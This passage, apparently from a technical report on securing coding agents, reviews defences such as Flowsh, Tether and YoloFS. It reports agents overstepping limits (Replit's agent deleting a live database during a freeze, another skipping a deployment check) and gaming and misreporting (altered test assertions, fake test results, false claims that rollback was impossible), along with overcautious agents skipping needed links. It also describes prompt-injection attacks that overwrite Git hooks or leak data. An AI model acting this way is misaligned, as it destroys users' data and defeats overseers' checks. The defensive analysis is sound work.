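The agent can finish the patch without asking anybody if it looks things up before opening private code. The last row shows the drawback of keeping labels on files. The file kept its label after the old session ended, so the agent could not send the request from a new session.

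Some entries in this configuration are generous. For example, it labels anything from a package repository as trusted, although anyone can publish on the largest public ones. If an agent in a trusted context installed a malicious package by mistake, perhaps because it misremembered a name, the package's code would count as trusted. The code could then change hooks and send private code anywhere without requesting approval.

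The general network rule is also a confidentiality rule and does little to prevent damage to remote systems. A hijacked agent usually needs a key to do such damage, and reading the key changes the command's label to secret. But if a separate program adds the key outside the sandbox, as Copilot's does for Git credentials, the label can stay public and the policy allows the request. Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions could account for what a request's credentials allow.

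### How Flowsh performed

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on two sets of harmless tasks, running each task three times. They wrote the first set, 17 "knowledge tasks" such as sorting GitHub issues, planning a week and comparing a private project with published papers. The second set was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which contains 89 command-line tasks.

They also built 19 attack cases from the knowledge tasks by planting instructions in emails, issues, chat messages and web pages. Eleven were attempts to overwrite a file that runs code later, such as a Git hook, and eight were attempts to send private data to the attacker's server. The test gave the attacker complete control of the model's output as soon as the planted text reached the model, so the results don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists prompt injection.

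The comparison included three sandboxes and a simpler label tracker:

- **Lax** allows every file change and network request.
- **Standard** follows Claude Code's settings. It lets commands write in the working and temporary folders, except to protected files, and contact a list of common development sites.
- **Strict** allows no file changes at all and lets commands contact only package repositories.
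- **The naive tracker** labels all shell output as untrusted and secret, and asks before every command.

Each system ran once with an approver and once without. With an approver, the Lax and Standard sandboxes also requested approval for every shell command, because neither can guarantee a command is safe. The ideal approver refused everything an attack had influenced and allowed everything else. Without an approver, the sandboxes allowed whatever their settings permitted, while Flowsh and the naive tracker refused anything that would have required approval.

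In the table, each pair gives the result with an approver and then without one.

| System | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed knowledge task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | Successful attacks without an approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 96.1% / 94.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% / 77.9% | 9.7 | 51 of 51 |
| Standard | 76.5% / 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% / 64.8% | 10.0 | 3 of 39 |
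| Strict | 47.1% / 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% / 2.2% | 0 | 0 of 39 |
| Naive tracker | 60.8% / 35.3% | 1.8 | 67.8% / 21.3% | 9.4 | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% / 58.8% | 1.2 | 67.8% / 61.8% | 0.4 | 0 of 40 |

With an approver, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than Lax on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. On Terminal-Bench, it completed the same share of tasks as the naive tracker with about one-twentieth of the approvals, so most of the benefit there came from observing what commands actually did.

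Terminal-Bench is a fairly easy test of labels, though. Its task files are trusted and public, so an agent that uses only those files has no secrets to leak. The benchmark also contains no attacks.

No attack succeeded against any system when the ideal approver was present, but that follows from how the approver works, so the number of requests is more informative. Flowsh averaged 1.2 requests before the approver stopped the attack, compared with 4.1 for Lax and 3.5 for Standard. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request was about the attack itself.

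Without an approver, the Standard sandbox stopped most attacks. Its three failures were all runs of the same attack, which wrote a VS Code settings file that can run commands. But all eight attempts to leak data used the attacker's own server. An attacker using an account on an approved site such as GitHub might have done better, as happened with Cowork's list of approved sites.

### Where the approvals came from

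All of Flowsh's approval requests on harmless knowledge tasks came from one of the four label combinations. The table groups the tasks by the join of the labels on the inputs they need.

| Inputs needed | Runs completed with an approver | Approvals per completed task | Runs completed without an approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| (trusted, public) | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| (trusted, secret) | 15 of 15 | 0 | 15 of 15 |
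| (untrusted, public) | 6 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| (untrusted, secret) | 21 of 27 | 2.48 | 6 of 27 (22.2%) |

The groups are small. With three runs per task, the first row covers one task and the third covers two. But the pattern is what one would expect from the policy, since the general network rule requires approval only for the combination of untrusted and secret.

The lack of approval requests in trusted and secret tasks also reflects a policy choice. Robust declassification lets an agent in a trusted context release private data, even by mistake, without requesting approval. Kim and colleagues note that users can remove this permission to catch such mistakes, but would then have to approve more actions. At least one of the 15 trusted and secret runs would probably have triggered an approval request under the stricter rule.

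For a coding agent, the last row matters most because it includes the bug fix. Without an approver, Flowsh failed 21 of those 27 runs. In 18 of the failures, it blocked either a network request or a call to an outside service that needed approval. An unattended agent doing this kind of work would often stop before finishing.

In one of the nine tasks in that group, the agent must fix a GitHub issue and open a pull request, which is almost exactly the bug fix. But this task shows little about how much labels hinder the agent, because the agent also failed it in the Lax sandbox in all three runs without an approver.

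Labels can affect the agent's behaviour even when Flowsh blocks nothing. In the six knowledge runs that failed despite having an approver, the agent was too cautious. It either ignored a link it needed because the link was in an untrusted issue, or cut off network access for a program it had downloaded.

### What the results leave open

Flowsh uses one label for a whole command, so it can refuse a harmless action. For example, a search through every file in a project opens .env, which makes the whole command secret even if the search finds no match in that file. Because Flowsh checks file changes with the command's final label, a file the command wrote before opening .env also becomes secret.

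Network labels are coarser still, because Flowsh assigns one label to each server. Everything from GitHub gets the same label, whether it is a stranger's issue or a colleague's reviewed code. In the tests, a separate program labelled responses from the GitHub connector in more detail, but Flowsh applies only the server's label when a shell command contacts GitHub directly.

Flowsh also ends every process when its command finishes, so developers can't start a server in one command and test it in the next, as they often do. This rule caused 21 of the 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs with an approver, close to the 26 runs by which Flowsh trailed Lax. In another 44 of the failed runs, Lax failed the same task all three times, so labels probably didn't cause those failures.

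The proxy handles only some kinds of network traffic and doesn't support direct name lookups. These limits may break some programs, but they also block the route that the `ping` attack on Claude Code used to leak keys.

Simple shell commands took 412 to 982 milliseconds each in a test, compared with 61 to 78 for Lax. Over whole tasks, the agent took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens, partly because every prompt included extra instructions about labels. A developer may accept this for a job that runs in the background. Kim and colleagues expect to reduce some of the delay by preparing sandboxes in advance.

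A company should expect worse results than the study's for two reasons. The study's approver never made a mistake, whereas most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether Flowsh's information helps people decide correctly. They also chose the knowledge tasks and assigned the right labels to the files for each one, while a company would have to label its own files and would get some wrong.

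The attacks were also limited to attempts to change a protected file or send out private data, the two things the policy forbids. The policy would have allowed an attack that put a back door in a source file in the working folder. No attack succeeded, which is good evidence that Flowsh enforces its rules against a fully hijacked model, but little evidence about harm that the rules allow.

### Other ways to watch the shell

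Kim and colleagues name LOMAC as an earlier system similar to Flowsh, though LOMAC tracked only integrity. Several other systems from 2026 also follow an agent's effects beyond its tool calls, but they use the information in different ways.

#### ActPlane

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to processes, files and network connections inside the Linux kernel. If a process reads .env, the file's label passes to any program the process starts and any file it writes. A rule can then block a connection to an outside server. The agent can translate a project's written instructions into rules because it knows, for instance, which command runs the tests. It can add restrictions this way but can't weaken those the user set before it started.

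The test used 38 rules from real projects and 190 recorded sequences of actions, some of which broke the rules. ActPlane produced the right outcome in 75.8% of cases, compared with 45.3% to 53.7% for the other systems, including FIDES. When a harmless-looking command hid the forbidden action inside another program, the systems that checked only tool calls caught almost nothing. These results support watching effects in the operating system, but they are weaker evidence about leaks because many of the rules concerned the order of work, such as running the tests before recording a change.

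In the cases that ActPlane detected, the agent went on to comply 97.7% of the time when ActPlane explained which rule the agent had broken, and 31.4% of the time when ActPlane refused without explanation. ActPlane slowed the workloads by 1.9% to 8.4%, but it doesn't hold file changes in a temporary layer for later approval.

#### DualView

*DualView* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of hidden variables to the agent's files. (Juhee Kim also worked on Flowsh.) The agent sees a placeholder wherever a file contains untrusted text, while people and ordinary programs see the original. If the agent saves a web page and opens the file a week later, it still sees only the placeholder, so an instruction in the page can't reach the agent through the file.

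DualView blocked every attack in its tests, and an agent using it completed nearly as many tasks as one without protection. It was designed for personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which can often move text around without reading it. An agent fixing a bug has to read the bug report, so a placeholder would hide the information it needs.

#### Tether

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built mainly at Google, is the system most like Flowsh. Both run each command in a disposable layer and hold network requests until they have checked them. Tether infers simpler actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file", from the command's calls to the operating system, and then applies its policy to those actions.

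Tether can pass a label from one file to another without changing the agent's own label. For example, an agent can copy the private inventory to a new place and still contact a public site, as long as it hasn't seen the contents and doesn't upload the copy.

Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They proved, for example, that under their 24 rules, data labelled with the most secret of four levels never enters the agent's context. They also proved that an agent can't change most protected files after seeing either sensitive or untrusted data. This is stricter than Flowsh's example, in which secrecy has no effect on file changes. The proofs cover the actions Tether infers, so they depend on it inferring them correctly.

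Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of system administration and software tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. They ran a version of Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, on the same recordings:

| Reviewer | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
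| Auto mode with its usual rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it couldn't determine the scripts' effects from the command. Tether had an advantage because Sistla and colleagues had refined its policy using recordings from these benchmarks. Its rate of wrong refusals could be higher on other work. Seventeen of the 74 involved commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opened secret files without necessarily using their contents. Flowsh has the same difficulty.

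"Within its scope" also excludes many recordings. The 344 attacks involved only actions that Tether can trace. Recordings with background processes or databases went into a separate test, in which Tether could block such actions but not follow the data through them. Among the other recordings that Sistla and colleagues could replay, 28.2% in one collection and 22.1% in the other required somebody to understand the content. Their example is a malicious change to code in a file that the agent has permission to edit. Labels cannot distinguish this change from a good patch, because both can come from the same inputs and end up in the same file.

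## Damage by a trusted agent, and how its output earns trust

An integrity label records which sources influenced a change, not whether the change is correct. An agent that has read only trusted material can still delete the wrong files, and the deletion will be labeled as trusted.

Biba knew his rules left this gap. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* divides threats to a program into external and internal ones. An external threat comes from another program, which may change the first program's files or feed it false data. An internal threat arises when the program itself is malicious or, more likely, incorrect. Biba compared these with threats to a person's health. Rules about who may come near a person or their kitchen can prevent a stabbing or a poisoning, but they don't help someone who neglects their own health. Biba's access rules have the same limit, and they assume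 that somebody has already verified that the program behaves properly.

Tracking labels helps against prompt injection because the threat is external. An agent's own misjudgements are an internal threat, and nobody can yet verify a language model in the way Biba had in mind. Such misjudgements also seem to be common. Among the 290 reports of file damage and leaks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the model chose a wrong action in 130 and followed planted instructions in 21. Public reports aren't a representative sample, though, and victims may not notice a successful injection.

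### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. In its own account, SaaStr adds that Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters, and that the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries returned nothing.

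None of these accounts mentions an attacker. If Lemkin had used a system that tracks labels, they would probably have looked like this:

| Input or action | Integrity label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's requests and the freeze | Trusted | He is the user |
| The application's code | Trusted | The agent wrote it at his request |
| The empty query results | Trusted | They came from his own database |
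| The command to delete the data | Trusted | It is the join of the labels above |

The integrity policy that Kim and colleagues use requires a trusted context and trusted arguments, and the deletion has both. The freeze doesn't change this, because the policy checks who influenced an action, not whether the action follows the user's instructions. A stricter system that labelled records about outsiders as untrusted might have asked for approval, but only by luck, since that label doesn't depend on the freeze either.

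Labels are more useful against accidental leaks than against accidental deletions. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A policy that compares the report's permitted readers with the site's audience would block the upload whatever the agent's reason. No similar comparison exists for a deletion, since the same command may be correct on a test database and disastrous on a live one.

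The agent also gave Lemkin poor information about recovering from the damage. When he asked, it answered that a rollback would not work, but he managed to restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

### How often agents overstep

Researchers call this kind of behaviour overeager. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an overeager action as one that the user's request doesn't authorise, even implicitly, and that either changes something or reads a sensitive file. In one of their tests, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another, .env.old, is the only copy of the keys to a live system. Of the four agents they tried, three deleted it.

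The main experiment used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the runs without this statement and in none of the runs with it. Clear written limits therefore seem to help, although Lemkin's warnings didn't help. Users also seldom list everything an agent must leave alone.

A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested four agent programs and five models and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The method steered the tests towards the situations that caused the most trouble, so this figure doesn't estimate the everyday rate. The agent program accounted for 56% of the variation between program-model pairings, the model for 21%, and the interaction between the two for the rest.

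It is hard to draw conclusions about particular products, though. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask, had the lowest rates in the first study, between 0.2% and 4.5%, but OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate in the second, 57.2%.

Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen. This figure comes from a test on 52 real cases, of which auto mode missed about nine, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be from 70% to 91%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

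Anthropic later compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

### Clark and Wilson's alternative

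Businesses had to deal with damage by trusted people long before they had computers. An accountant authorized to open the ledger can still make a mistake or steal. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned the traditional remedies into a security model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Anderson, Stajano and Lee, in *Security Policies*, describe the model as an abstraction of double-entry bookkeeping. Researchers met in October 1987 to respond to it, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

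Clark and Wilson divide data into two kinds. Constrained data is whatever the business must keep correct, such as account balances. Everything else, including anything a customer types in, is unconstrained. Two kinds of program handle the constrained data:

- An **integrity verification procedure** checks that the data is valid at a given moment. For a bank account, it might check that yesterday's balance + deposits − withdrawals = today's balance.
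- A **transformation procedure** changes the data from one valid state to another. A transfer, for example, must take money from one account and add the same amount to another.

Nobody may change constrained data except through a transformation procedure. If the data is valid at the start and every procedure preserves validity, the data stays valid by the same kind of induction that Bell and LaPadula used. But here the business defines "valid", so validity can reflect whether the data is correct.

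The model has nine rules. People must carry out the certification rules (C1 to C5), because these require understanding the particular business. The computer applies the enforcement rules (E1 to E4). Most of the nine rules have a close counterpart in software work.

| Rule | What it requires | Counterpart in a software project |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures establish that constrained data is valid | Tests and other checks on the main branch, the project's official code |
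| C2 | Somebody certifies that each transformation procedure preserves validity, and lists the data it may change | Engineers examine the merge and deployment scripts |
| C3 | The list of permissions separates people's duties | The author of a change can't approve it |
| C4 | Each procedure adds enough to a permanent log to reconstruct what it did | A record of merges and deployments that the agent can't edit |
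| C5 | A procedure that accepts unconstrained data turns it into valid constrained data or rejects it | Tests and review before a merge |
| E1 | Only certified procedures change constrained data | A protected branch, which refuses direct changes |
| E2 | Each user runs only the listed procedures on the listed data | The agent may open a pull request but not merge or deploy |
| E3 | The system authenticates each user | The agent has its own account |
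| E4 | Only a certifier changes the lists, and certifiers don't run what they certify | The agent can't change branch rules, and whoever sets them doesn't merge under them |

These rules would have blocked the Replit deletion even though every label was trusted. The live database would be constrained data, and the agent would have no procedure for emptying it. Someone would still have to certify the agent's other procedures, but a short deployment script is much easier to examine than a language model.

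The model depends on a definition of validity, and that part fits software less well. A ledger has to balance, but no equation establishes that a program does what its users want. Tests check only some of the program's behaviour, so a patch can pass them all and still contain a back door. Rule C5 also requires the procedure to handle every possible input correctly, and a review of arbitrary code can't meet that standard.

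#### Separation of duty

The certification rules depend on people, so Clark and Wilson divided sensitive work between several people. One person might order goods, another record their arrival and a third authorise the payment, so that a single employee can't pay a friend's company for goods that never came. Employees could still conspire, so Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each job at random to make this harder.

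A coding agent should count as a separate party with fewer rights than the developer who launched it. If it uses the developer's account, the code host can't distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's, and the agent may be able to approve its own patch. Anthropic gives Claude Cowork a separate token with limited rights for each session, and can revoke it without affecting the user's own token.

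### From an untrusted issue to merged code

Clark and Wilson's rule C5 is where endorsement takes place, since it turns untrusted input into data that the business relies on. In the bug fix, the customer's issue never becomes trusted. The company endorses the patch instead, in these steps:

| Step | Who performs it | Label afterwards | Endorsement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the issue | Customer | Issue: (untrusted, public) | No |
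| Write the patch | Agent | Patch: (untrusted, secret) | No |
| Run the company's tests in a sandbox | Test service | Patch: (untrusted, secret) | No, but the result is evidence for the reviewer |
| Read and approve the patch | A second developer | Patch: (untrusted, secret) | Yes, this is the decision |
| Check the approval and test results, then merge | Code host | Main branch: (trusted, secret) | Yes, this puts the decision into effect |
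| Release the new version | Release manager, through a deployment gate | Live program: trusted | A second endorsement, for use by customers |

The approval has to apply to one exact version of the patch. Otherwise, the agent could add a change after the review, and the code host would merge code that nobody had read. LOMAC once had a similar flaw, in which a program could replace a file name after LOMAC checked it but before the kernel used it.

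The test service should also take its tests and settings from the main branch. If it takes them from the patch, the agent controls the check on its own work.

The developer who launched the agent could approve the patch in a colleague's place. That developer knows what the fix was supposed to do, but may share the agent's assumptions about the cause of the crash. A colleague who reads the patch is more likely to question those assumptions. As agents produce more patches, approval fatigue could lead reviewers to approve them without reading them.

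Deployment gates, which hold a release until certain checks pass, work only if the agent can't turn them off. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a deployment command failed a check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. Under rule E2, the agent's account would not have permission to use that option.

### When one agent writes the code, the tests and the review

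Suppose the agent misreads the customer's report and decides that the program should ignore a damaged settings file, when it should repair the file. It writes a patch that makes the program ignore the file and a test that expects this behaviour. A second run of the same agent reviews the patch, sees that the test passes and approves the patch. The project's records now show a patch, a passing test and an approval, all based on the same misreading.

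An agent may also change a test so that its code passes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites three reports of agents that altered assertions, the lines in a test that state the expected result, instead of fixing the program. In one, the agent also produced fake test results. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that Replit's agent had faked data.

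A company can treat its existing tests as constrained data, so that changing one requires separate approval. For a new bug, somebody other than the agent could write a test before the agent starts. If that test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code, it is much better evidence that the patch fixes the bug than a test the agent wrote afterwards.

Adding a second model as a reviewer helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. If each of two reviewers misses 17% of bad changes, both will miss about 3% (0.17 × 0.17) when their mistakes are independent, but 17% when they always make the same mistakes. Two runs of one model probably share more mistakes than a model and a person do. An attacker who finds wording that misleads the model writing a change may also mislead the model reviewing it.

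A reviewer can judge a patch less well if it reads the author's justification. When Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and tool outputs to its classifier's input, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the shorter input without them is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's own account on the decision. A reviewing model might likewise do better with just the request, the patch and independent test results.

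A model's approval of an untrusted patch is also labeled untrusted, because the patch is in the reviewing model's prompt. A company can still accept the approval as endorsement, but it would then be relying on the model to judge untrusted data correctly, which is the assumption Biba's ring policy makes. This may be reasonable for a change to a help page. For code that handles passwords, a careful human reviewer would provide a more independent check.

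### Notes and instructions that return as trusted

Coding agents often save notes for later sessions, and many projects have instruction files that the agent reads whenever it starts. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in any of these files will return each time the agent reads the file. Flowsh and SPA address this by keeping the original label with the saved text.

Labels don't help when a trusted session produces a note that is wrong. An agent might conclude from an old script that nobody uses a certain database and write in its notes that the database is safe to empty. The label correctly records that only trusted material influenced the note. A week later, an agent in another session reads the note along with the developer's instructions and has no reason to doubt it.

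Under Clark and Wilson's model, a project's instruction file would be constrained data. The agent could propose a change to it, but the change would take effect only after somebody else reviewed it. Reviewing every temporary note would be impractical, so an agent program could instead present the notes as unconfirmed records and accept standing instructions only from reviewed files. The language model might still follow a bad note, but the note wouldn't have the same status as the developer's own rules.

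In 28 of the 290 reports, by contrast, an instruction disappeared when the agent program shortened a long session. Enforcing a rule such as "never touch the live database" through the database's permissions is therefore safer than stating it in the prompt.

Reports from subagents need similar caution. Anthropic notes that a main agent may trust a subagent's summary more than a raw web page, even though the page may have influenced the summary. Before a subagent's results return to the main agent, Anthropic's classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning but still passes on the results.

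### Limits that don't depend on the cause

Some controls reduce the damage whether the agent has misunderstood its task or an attacker has misled it. The simplest is to prevent the agent from making changes. Anthropic observes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to a live system. Read-only access would have prevented the Replit deletion, but it doesn't prevent leaks.

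Claude Cowork lets the user share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The third option suits an agent that needs to add and edit files but not remove them. But forbidding deletion doesn't protect a file's contents if the agent can still empty the file. Damaging writes were slightly more common than deletions (44% and 39%) among the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

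Another option is to give the agent a copy. After Lemkin's loss, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. According to its current documentation, a published application uses the production database while the editor keeps using the development one, so later development work doesn't directly change live data. SaaStr reports that the two had previously been a single database, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

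Backups help only if the agent can't destroy them too. Qu and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which an agent in Cursor erased the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with a backup on the same volume. An agent may also be able to delete the Git history on a developer's machine, because Git keeps it in an ordinary folder. Claude Code takes snapshots, but according to Wang and Zheng (2026), they don't capture changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package.

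### YoloFS: changes that the user can take back

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a paper from the 2026 SOSP conference on operating systems, presents YoloFS, a file system that makes an agent's changes reversible. YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the real files, and has three main parts.

Like Flowsh, YoloFS stages changes in a separate area. Unlike Flowsh, it stages every change, whatever its label. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net result and commits or discards it.

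After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by marking a point in its journal of changes, and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

With progressive permission, the user doesn't have to write a complete policy in advance. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user to allow or deny access. The answer can become a rule for later commands. If nobody replies in time, YoloFS denies access.

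YoloFS handles changes and sensitive reads differently because a user can discard a bad change but can't undo the reading of a secret. By default, the agent may work inside the project without asking, but it needs permission to open files in the user's home folder. Protecting a .env file inside the project would require a separate rule.

The agent can't commit its changes, approve its own requests or alter the rules, because the kernel recognises commands from the agent's side and rejects any that would do these things. The agent proposes changes and the user accepts them, which is the separation of duty that Clark and Wilson wanted.

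#### What happened in the tests

The researchers gave 11 routine jobs with hidden side effects to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. For example, a command that was supposed to check the code's style also deleted source files. Some commands were short scripts that the agent could read, and others were compiled programs.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one of the 11 jobs. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but accepted them as a normal part of the job. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took to be how the deployment worked.

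The real files were safe in all 11 cases because YoloFS was still holding the changes. The study didn't test whether users would have found the three remaining problems before committing. The agent's explanation sounds most reasonable in those cases, so a hurried user might well accept the changes. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code each. In a large project, one bad deletion would be harder to notice among hundreds of legitimate changes.

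On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the average number of questions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex did equally well, with 100% success and 0.4 questions per task, so YoloFS's advantage over Codex is that it shows and undoes changes.

In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS ran about as fast as an ordinary Linux file system, except for an extra 3.5 seconds at the end, when it committed more than 100,000 files.

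YoloFS covers only files, so it could not have reversed a deletion in Replit's remote database. A company could protect a database similarly by having the agent write and test each change on a copy. After somebody reviewed the change, a separate deployment procedure would apply it to the live database. The company would still need a backup outside the agent's reach, because a reviewer can approve a change that destroys data.
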